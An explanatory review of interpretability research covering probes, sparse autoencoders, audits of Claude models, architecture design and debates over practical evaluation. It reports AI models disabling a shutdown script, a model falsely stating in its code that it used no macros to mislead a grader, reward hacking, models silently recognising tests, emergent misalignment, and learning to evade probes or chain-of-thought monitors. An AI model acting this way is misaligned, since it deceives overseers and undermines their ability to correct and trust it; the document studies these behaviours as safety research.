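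An auditor can catch a false claim about the text by reading the text, but has no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning, which matter more to an audit. The researchers found that removing true claims from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

Even so, the method did well on the model with the hidden goal. An AI agent using it could discover, without access to the training data, that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models. SAEs didn't reliably help the agent, with or without that data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

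The autoencoder had advantages that an auditor can't always expect. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented paper. The result also depended on the layer, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it soon found the invented paper without the autoencoder.

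### Plain probes and SAE features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already become less hopeful about SAEs. It had expected probes to generalise better if they used a few SAE features instead of the raw activations. A probe trained on raw activations can learn a misleading pattern in its training data, as the profession classifier did with gender, and a probe restricted to a few clearly labelled features might avoid this.

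This mostly didn't happen, and probes on SAE features did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. In 2025 the team gave SAE research a lower priority. In a later result, however, classifiers built on SAE features seem better than simpler ones at detecting personal information, though the simpler ones did better on text that was all in English.

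The team still considers SAEs useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, as when Anthropic compared two versions of Sonnet 4.5. When researchers can name the property in advance, the team recommends collecting examples and training a plain probe. It considers probes that help prevent misuse to be one of the useful products of work on model internals.

### A model that disabled its own shutdown

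The same team investigated a behaviour that seemed to require looking inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer. It was told that requesting the next problem would at some point shut it down before it had finished them all. The computer also contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This might suggest a drive for self-preservation.

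Internal methods take a lot of resources to use on a model of this size, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The model appeared confused, because it had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, and couldn't do both. When the researchers changed the prompt to give the shutdown absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

The change of wording is better evidence than the chain of thought, which may be inaccurate. If conflicting orders caused the resistance, clearer orders should have ended it, and they did. Resistance caused by a strong drive to survive would more likely have persisted. But the explanation may not cover other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer wording. DeepMind's researchers couldn't examine those models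 closely because OpenAI does not publish them. They suspect that a model trained on programming may treat a shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

### Audits of newer models before release

The system card for Sonnet 4.5 recommends that audits of model internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. It uses the results to judge how far to trust the behavioural tests, not as a separate test that a model must pass. Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders in its audits of the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, mostly to explain behaviour that testers had already noticed.

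The most useful diagnosis concerned early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the answer began, the descriptions showed a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, then searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions had led them to the cause of a fault that outside testing had already revealed.

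In another case, testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which raised the question of whether it was lying. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model relied on its earlier answer, which had influenced the output more than the calculator's result had.

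In a more worrying example from its training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead the grader. Anyone who read the code could find the false statement, but the model's written output didn't mention a grader.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of something that outside tests miss is again about models recognising that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model recognised more than 5% of the tests in ten of the evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never said so. For comparison, the method flagged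 two of 50 ordinary programming sessions at Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the test questions to sound more like messages from real users, though some of these differences were too small to be conclusive.

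The percentages themselves mean little, because checking more tokens would flag more responses. The method can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this, probably because 50 random tokens seldom include the few where the suspicion appears. Anthropic plans to include the measure in future audits. Asking the model afterwards whether it had faced a test would be simpler, but the answer might be dishonest, or based on clues that the model missed the first time and found on rereading. A plain probe might avoid both problems.

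## Can interpretability help to build better models?

Understanding an existing model might be more useful for building the next one than for repairing or auditing the current one. Developers could choose a better design, steer training away from a known fault, or make the new model easier to interpret. Advocates most often point to design, and a favourite example is the induction head.

### Induction heads

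An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again, the head raises the score of "Potter". It relies on a second head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's running vector a record of the token before it. The vector at "Potter" therefore records that "Harry" came just before. At the second "Harry", the induction head locates the vector with that record and copies "Potter" to the output. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in the training data.

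*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what came earlier in its prompt. The researchers measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, it improved abruptly just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

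### H3 and Mamba

A transformer compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. State-space models need less computation because they process one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size, called the state. But in 2022 they still predicted text less well than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two artificial tasks that Olsson's team had linked to in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when it meets "a" again. These are the accuracies of two-layer models, in percent:

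| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 (new) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across a text. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes three signals, Q, K and V, from each token and combines them as:

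Q ⊙ Remember(Shift(K) ⊙ V)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, Shift delays a signal by one token, and Remember keeps a running total. Suppose the text is "a 2 c 4 a", Q and K are 1 at each "a" and 0 elsewhere, and V is the value of each number and 0 for letters.

| | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift(K) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift(K) ⊙ V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
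| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output, after multiplying by Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The layer stores the 2 because it follows an "a", and releases it when "a" returns.

On ordinary web text, H3 reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the older state-space models. A version of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer. However, one of the older designs also reached 19.8 with two attention layers, so the new layer accounts for little of that advantage over the transformer.

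A year later, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed another limitation. Earlier state-space models updated their state in the same way at every token, so they couldn't choose what to keep. In Mamba the update depends on the token. In the simplest case:

new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × input

The model computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When g is 0, it ignores the token, which may be a filler such as "um", and when g is 1, it discards the old state and stores the new token. In a test of copying certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones, making g depend on the token was enough to raise accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. Mamba also learned the induction-head task on texts of 256 tokens and then solved it perfectly on texts of a million tokens. No other method tested worked on texts more than twice as long as those in training.

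Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3. Orgad and colleagues say it directly influenced Mamba's selective updates. The architecture papers support part of this. Interpretability helped the researchers decide what a new layer should be able to do, but mostly not how to build it. Fu and colleagues built H3 to solve two tasks, and cite Olsson's team for why those tasks matter, but they describe the layer's form as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an existing approximation of attention that takes less computation. For Mamba, Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from the induction-head and copying tasks, but they took the specific form of the update from the gates in recurrent networks, an older kind of model.

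Engineers might have found the same weakness without studying any attention heads. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 models and traced 82% of the gap between attention and the best convolution-based alternatives to one ability, recalling information from earlier in the text. This finding came from a close analysis of which tokens the models predicted badly, not of their internals. But the paper came a year after H3, when researchers already had reason to examine recall.

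The original explanation of in-context learning may also be partly wrong. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 language models on tasks where the prompt gives ten solved examples and one new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with over a billion weights, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads, provided the most important function-vector heads stayed intact. Ablating function-vector heads did serious damage even when the main induction heads remained. Induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models on Olsson's measure of in-context learning, the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which captures a different ability from learning a task from examples.

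Induction heads still matter for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating them reduced two small models to chance accuracy on an artificial sequence task. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. Which heads matter most in a transformer made little difference for H3 and Mamba, because recall turned out to be a weakness of state-space models.

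### Register tokens

Vision transformers offer a cleaner example. They cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, an image model from Meta, did badly with a method that finds objects from a model's internal maps of an image. About 2% of the patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches were mostly in plain background, such as sky, where a patch looks like its neighbours.

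Probes showed what these vectors contained. A probe could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal vector, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. The long vectors held more information about the whole image. A classifier naming the type of aircraft in a photograph was right 17.1% of the time with one normal vector and 79.1% of the time with one long vector. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, overwriting their local detail.

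They therefore gave the model its own scratch paper. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch, and discarded them at the end. After training with registers, the long vectors disappeared. These are the scores for three models that learned from labels, captions and images alone, respectively:

| Model | Segmentation, without → with registers | Object discovery, without → with registers |
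|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The gains were large only in object discovery, which depends on clean internal maps, and even there OpenCLIP got slightly worse. Still, the link from understanding to improvement is much more direct than for Mamba. The researchers diagnosed a fault, made a change that the diagnosis suggested, and compared models with and without the change. *Memory Transformers* had already used extra tokens for translation in 2020, but Darcet's team showed why image models need them.

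*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) takes the diagnosis further by identifying the neurons that create the long vectors. It then edits their activations to imitate registers, so a developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

### How often do other researchers credit interpretability?

A few good examples don't show that such influence is common. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied it using a citation network of about 185,000 papers around two leading language-processing conferences, a survey of 138 people, and a close reading of 556 papers. The study included any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, which is far broader than mechanistic interpretability.

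Most citations of interpretability research came from outside the subfield. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas, and only nine of the 138 said it did not affect their work at all. Respondents generally thought progress from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Respondents overall rated it least helpful for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant.

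It is also hard to tell from citations what interpretability research changed. Mosbach and colleagues found many new methods that drew heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them. According to Orgad and colleagues, the same study shows that most citations do not credit interpretability with a change in training, architecture or evaluation. The survey probably overstates the field's influence, since 39% of respondents worked in it and others interested in it were more likely to answer.

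Potts reaches a more favourable conclusion partly because he counts more work as interpretability. He includes informal studies of attention that led to better ways of encoding a token's position, which helped to make very long prompts possible. If all careful analysis of a network counts as interpretability, then interpretability has plainly improved models, but the case for reverse engineering in particular is much weaker.

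### Preventing emergent misalignment

Understanding a model can also guide its training without changing its design. One approach is to estimate which training examples help and which do harm. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that selected its examples this way and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Other methods act on the model's activations during training, and researchers now test these mainly on emergent misalignment.

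In emergent misalignment, bad training data on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. This suggests that the model had learned something about the character of the assistant, not just about code.

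OpenAI researchers found evidence of such a character later that year. They compared SAE features before and after the harmful training and identified one they called the "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to a normal model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them. The feature's activity also helped to predict which models would be misaligned. However, ordinary further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

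Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to prevent the problem instead. The researchers first look for directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions. If the unwanted direction is (1, 0), for example, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Strengthening the concept then doesn't improve the training score, so training doesn't push the model to strengthen it. The finished model runs without the ablation. In the insecure-code experiments, the method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten without harming performance on the training task.

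Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, uses steering vectors for character traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Counterintuitively, the researchers add the vector for a bad trait while fine-tuning on bad data, to limit how much of that trait the model learns. Suppose this training would normally change the weights to raise the model's malice level from 1 to 5. If steering already supplies the extra 4, training has little left to change, and the model is back near 1 when the researchers remove the vector. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this limited the unwanted change with little loss of general ability. The researchers could also use the vectors to measure the change. Across many training runs, how far a model moved along a vector correlated with how strongly the finished model showed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

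These results are better evidence that interpretability is useful than most repairs of finished models, because researchers used their understanding of the model to change what it learned. But in each case they had caused the fault deliberately and knew what to look for. A developer who knew that the data contained insecure code could remove it. The methods would be most useful where nobody can clean the data, or where data that are mostly good also teach something unwanted.

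### A probe as a reward

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research and tools, wants to make this kind of control routine. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares today's training to throwing fertiliser at a tree, and the company's aim to growing a bonsai. In its first demonstration, Goodfire tries to reduce hallucination, a model's habit of making up facts. Two of the company's leaders discuss this work in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution.

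The researchers train a probe to detect hallucinations from a model's activations. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model more when the probe detects fewer hallucinations. They also use the probe to steer the model while it runs. Using the probe could be much cheaper than having people check every claim, and it could cover open-ended answers that have no answer key.

Goodfire has a clear interest in the outcome, having just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The podcast presents the method as a proof of concept, and the evidence for it comes from the company. A convincing independent check would have to count false statements without using the probe, and compare the method with using a reward from an ordinary fact-checking model.

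### Will the model learn to hide?

A model can earn such a reward by no longer making things up, or by representing its inventions in a form that the probe doesn't recognise. Training favours whichever is easier. In the worst case, the developer ends up with a model that hallucinates as before and a probe that no longer works. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

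Similarly, when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat, the model learned to cheat without stating that intention.

To make it harder for the model to learn to evade the probe, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes text written by the model in training, and the probe examines the copy's activations. Since training doesn't change the copy, the model can improve its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations. The model might still learn to write falsehoods that don't register as false in the copy's activations. The probe also can't detect a plan that exists only in the new model's activations, so the method suits hallucination better than deception.

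The company's leaders also argue that developers should avoid working against the training process. If the data reward a behaviour and a monitor punishes it, training will probably produce a model that evades the monitor. It is safer to make the desired behaviour the easiest one to learn. The added persona vector follows this principle because it removes the pressure on the model to change. Ablation is easier to circumvent, because a model might learn to represent the forbidden concept along another direction.

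Developers could also keep some tools out of training and use them only for audits. This helps only partly, because if an audit finds a fault and they adjust the training until the model passes, as in Amodei's comparison with repeated medical scans, they are still selecting for models that pass the audit. This selection pressure is far weaker than in reinforcement learning, which may adjust a model thousands of times, but it grows with every round. Goodfire's leaders say their own techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on leading models yet.

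### Models that are readable from the start

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by training a model whose parts are easy to understand, but such a model is usually less capable. Unrestricted training could in principle produce the same model, so the restriction can't improve the best possible score on the training objective, and it often makes it worse. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, for example, need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability.

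Restricting a model can sometimes improve it, because training doesn't find the best possible model and a good training score isn't the final goal. A profession classifier that cannot represent gender may do worse on biased training data but better on people outside it. Registers made image models' internal maps easier to read and slightly improved most scores. Both restrictions happened to remove something harmful, whereas forcing most weights to zero also removes a lot of what is useful.

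Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, prefers to make a system's larger structure readable. One proposal would build a capable system out of weaker language models that send each other messages in plain English, so that people could read any deceptive plan. The individual models would remain opaque, and the proposal assumes that their messages accurately reflect their reasoning. Running several models for every token would also be expensive.

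### Does it speed up capabilities more than safety?

Some safety researchers object to the aim of building better models. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that insights into how models work could bring powerful AI closer before anyone can make it safe. He urged researchers to keep findings private if they could significantly advance capabilities. Segerie adds that capabilities are easier to improve than safety, because developers can measure speed and accuracy but lack clear measures of safety. He cites as examples the architectures that followed from induction heads, and a method for speeding up models that closely resembles an interpretability tool for reading a model's intermediate layers.

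Goodfire replies that the same tools make models more useful, more reliable and better aligned. For example, a model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. Orgad and colleagues likewise want to count improvements in safety and in performance as successes. But this doesn't answer Soares's objection. He could accept that a finding sometimes improves both and still think it does more harm than good, because it leaves less time for safety work.

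Both sides' claims also depend on how much induction heads contributed to H3 and Mamba. If they were decisive, interpretability has a strong record of improving models and Segerie has a strong example of the danger, but both claims are weaker if they mainly supplied a useful test, as the architecture papers suggest. Potts, who defends the field's practical record, said in 2025 that he still could not point to a comparable success in safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic that year, its behaviour revealed the problem, and changes to training and to the system's instructions fixed it.

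The work on emergent misalignment is more encouraging, because preventing a model from turning malicious does little to make it more capable. Secrecy would also harm safety, because if Goodfire kept its methods private, nobody outside the company could test whether its models had stopped hallucinating or had learned to hallucinate without the probe detecting it.

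## Should interpretability be judged by its practical results?

Some researchers want to judge interpretability by what it helps people do, such as fix a model, catch a dangerous one or build a better one. Their reasons differ, and they disagree about which results count and how long researchers may pursue a question without producing any.

### Alice and Bob

In 2015, users discovered that Google's image-recognition software often labelled Black people as gorillas. Stephen Casper turned the case into a parable in *EIS II*, part of a 2023 series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes an explanation with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as the explanation suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans.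 Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people it includes, and suggests retraining the model on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

Casper concludes that engineers should hold easy and difficult methods to the same standard. His argument is roughly this:

1. People study a model's workings in order to do something else, such as finding and fixing faults.
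2. Other methods, such as inspecting the training data, can serve the same purposes.
3. Methods that serve the same purpose should face the same test.
4. Therefore, an interpretability method deserves credit for how well it serves its purpose compared with any other method, however deep or difficult it is.

Casper made up the outcome, so the parable illustrates his rule but is not evidence for it. The profession classifier that relied on gender is a real case of the same kind, because a developer with balanced data could simply retrain it.

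One of Casper's readers pointed out that, as of 2018, Google had stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. This change would get a perfect score on a test that counted only offensive mistakes, even though the software could no longer recognise gorillas. Giving every method the same test helps only if the test covers what people care about.

Another reader objected that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and that people were right to judge them separately until they improved. Casper accepts that Alice's work might lead to something useful later. But even when electric cars were worse, anyone could measure their range and speed and see whether they were catching up. The comparison therefore supports both patience with a new method and measuring it the same way as its rivals.

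A more serious objection is that only mechanistic interpretability may be able to detect a model that behaves well until some rare situation arises. Casper replies that AI can do great harm without deceiving anyone, and that other methods can also help against deception. Still, in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he named interpretability as one of a few approaches that could find such hidden behaviour, so there may be no easy alternative like Bob's for this problem.

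Casper also gave Filan several reasons for his emphasis on engineering. If powerful AI arrives soon, people will need working tools to examine it. Most interpretability research in AI safety was aimed at basic understanding, so he wanted to move the field towards a more even balance. Applications also show more clearly whether the field is making progress. He accepted that engineers benefit from basic science, often indirectly, but said that people had been making similar promises since around 2017 without any remarkable progress. Some of these reasons depend on circumstances. If most researchers moved to applications, for example, his point about balance would favour basic science.

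### Casper's three tests and five levels

Casper's series accepts three kinds of practical test for an explanation:

- It predicts how the model will handle interesting new inputs.
- It guides an edit that changes the model's behaviour as intended.
- It lets someone replace the model with a simpler program that does the same nontrivial task.

Only the editing test involves anything like a repair. The bracket circuit passed the prediction test when Gao and colleagues used it to predict failures on very long lists. The clock network shows why Casper asks for a nontrivial task. One line of code could replace that network, but a programmer could have written the line without studying the network.

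In 2024, Casper ranked interpretability research on five levels of rigour and said how far he thought the field had come.

| Level | What researchers have done | Casper's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pontification | Asserted an interpretation without testing it | Fairly common |
| Basic science | Confirmed a prediction, usually a simple one | Real science, but not necessarily useful |
| Toy demonstrations | Done a useful kind of task in an artificial or hand-picked case | Some solid recent work, including the repair of the profession classifier |
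| Useful engineering | Matched or beaten other methods at a useful task | Barely reached |
| Net safety benefit | Shown that a method reduces risk more than it advances capabilities | Not reached |

His example of useful engineering was a 2023 study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from its internals and taught them to skilled human players, who would have struggled to learn them any other way. A better candidate for safety came a year after Casper's ranking, when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it from recognising tests. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it could not think of an alternative it would expect to work better.

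Casper's top level is much harder to reach, and he wrote that if the field never reaches it, interpretability will have been at best "a big waste" for safety. Whether a method reaches that level is also hard to measure, because it requires weighing the risks the method reduces against any speed-up in AI development it causes. Casper expects interpretability to favour safety on balance, since removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one, but he has little confidence that AI companies would use it only for that.

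### A North Star and a proxy task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. It also thought that newer models had made other questions more interesting, because they recognise tests, exploit flaws in their training rewards and show other behaviours that matter for safety. Its argument for a new approach has these steps:

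1. The main goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) to turn out well, and it may arrive within a few years.
2. Researchers easily fool themselves, and they make faster progress when they get regular feedback from experiments.
3. Nobody can experiment on future systems yet, but some tasks on today's models can show whether researchers are getting closer to a goal that will matter for those systems.
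4. Therefore, one more interpretability researcher will probably do more good by working on such tasks than by attempting complete reverse engineering.

The team calls the goal a North Star and the task a proxy task. For example, developers can't use tests to find out whether a future model is safe if it behaves differently while being tested. A suitable North Star is to prevent this difference. The proxy task is to take a current model that recognises tests and suppress that recognition. Researchers should judge a proxy task by whether succeeding at it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

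Google DeepMind thinks its earlier work on SAEs failed this test. In 2024 the team measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from trying SAEs on particular tasks, although the results were often disappointing.

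Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the hypothetical example of a lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It might score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks its goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the new approach but objects that it comes with no explanation of how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal.

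Testing a result in several ways partly answers Amer's objection. Such testing showed, for example, that the Claude agents' repair for prompt injection worked well on only one of three tests. But it catches only the failures that someone has thought to test for, and no test on a current model can confirm that a method will work on a future one. The objection therefore still stands, but it isn't a reason to prefer the older measures, because an SAE's reconstruction error and a researcher's sense of having understood something are also proxies.

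### A task can test understanding

The practical results Google DeepMind accepts include repairs and products, but also any prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out to be false. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives someone could look for the smallest change to the prompt that stops the deception. One who claims that a single direction in the activations controls refusal could predict that removing it will make the model comply with harmful requests. The game in which auditors look for a model's hidden goal also tests whether they understand the model.

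This brings the two sides much closer together. Sharkey and colleagues, who favour reverse engineering, already define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour. Google DeepMind adds that the result should also be stated in terms from outside the field. A causally important feature whose most typical texts seem to be about tests is weak evidence. Steering with a vector made from prompts about tests gives better evidence if it changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

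The team also wants researchers to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks, and expects this to be more controversial. Under that standard, a more complete account of a network would not count as progress until it let someone do or predict something new. A reverse engineer might reply that each step towards a complete account has value, even if the account becomes useful only when it is nearly complete.

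Google DeepMind does not want such work to stop. It calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several, and argues only that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach. It also says that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and distinguishes four kinds of work:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability | Work with model internals, such as steering or monitoring with probes |
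| Using only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

The team used to work only on mechanistic interpretability, and now works on everything in the table except standard machine learning. It doesn't classify the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as interpretability, because Anthropic used the model's internals mainly to control it. The success of the pragmatic programme would therefore not show that reverse engineering produces useful results. It might show only that researchers with the same skills had found more useful work.

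*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. The category is loose, since the review also associates Sharkey with it.

### Two weeks of exploration

Some projects begin with curiosity rather than a task. Google DeepMind encourages such projects if the researcher starts with something likely to matter, such as the behaviour of current leading models, and sets a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, though it accepts that some research, such as designing new architectures, needs longer. During that time researchers can follow any lead, but every few days they should ask what they have really found. At the end they look for a proxy task that can test their findings. If they can't find one, they should move on or set one more time limit.

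In one project that the team supervised, the check came last. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought, with the base model it was made from. The two models mostly predicted the same next token. They differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and rechecked its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well, which suggested that it could already reconsider a step but not identify when to do so.

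To test the idea, the researchers had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should backtrack. At those moments, a steering vector made the base model reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of this test only after forming the hypothesis, and Google DeepMind considers that order perfectly acceptable.

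Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic explores more freely. According to Google DeepMind, which asked Lindsey to compare the two approaches, his team picks an interesting question and experiments with features, probes and steering until it works out what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. One project started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. After a month or two, the researchers found that the main direction of variation in the activations they were studying seemed to represent this character. They needed this finding before they could ask a measurable question, such as whether keeping activation high along that direction would make the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable.

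The work on Sonnet 4.5 also started with curiosity about what would happen if the model were steered towards believing it was in real use. Optimising for the wrong target could have ruined this experiment. If the researchers had searched for the vectors that caused the most misbehaviour, the resulting rate would not have shown how the model normally behaves. They could try to suppress the model's recognition of tests as much as possible, but they had to measure the rate of misbehaviour without trying to change it.

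Google DeepMind uses the same work as its main example of a project planned from a North Star to a proxy task, but the work's history fits Lindsey's approach better. It is good evidence for checking a discovery against a task, but much weaker evidence for choosing the task in advance. The team attributes Lindsey's success to good judgement and early access to new models, which it thinks most researchers lack. That explanation is plausible, but it covers only one team's record and does not compare the two ways of working.

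The DeepMind team's experience suggests that setting a goal early helps. When the team read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, it found that the model sometimes recognised tests and expressed frustration in odd ways, including "My trust in reality is fading". It says this work was much less productive before it had a guiding goal. Three weeks after publishing its new approach, the team announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its open collection of SAEs. The release partly fits that approach, since the team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for and supports building tools that help others with proxy tasks.

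### Do simple baselines select against understanding?

Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing a new method only if those fail. Its researchers ended their study of Gemini's resistance to being shut down after reading the model's reasoning and rewording the prompt. Complex methods are worth using when they work better, but each extra part adds settings to choose and chances to make mistakes.

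In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh objects that this approach measures success in two ways, by whether researchers learned something about the model and by whether a chosen metric improved. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are compared with those of simpler methods that skip it. Over time, only projects that beat the simpler methods will survive, even if others explained more. Yogesh expects researchers to stop measuring understanding, and thinks they should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

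Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Their developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that a description may include things that aren't in the activation. Yogesh concludes that the method fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool. His doubt about safety is too pessimistic, because a method that often gets details wrong can still suggest where to look, as this one did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian.

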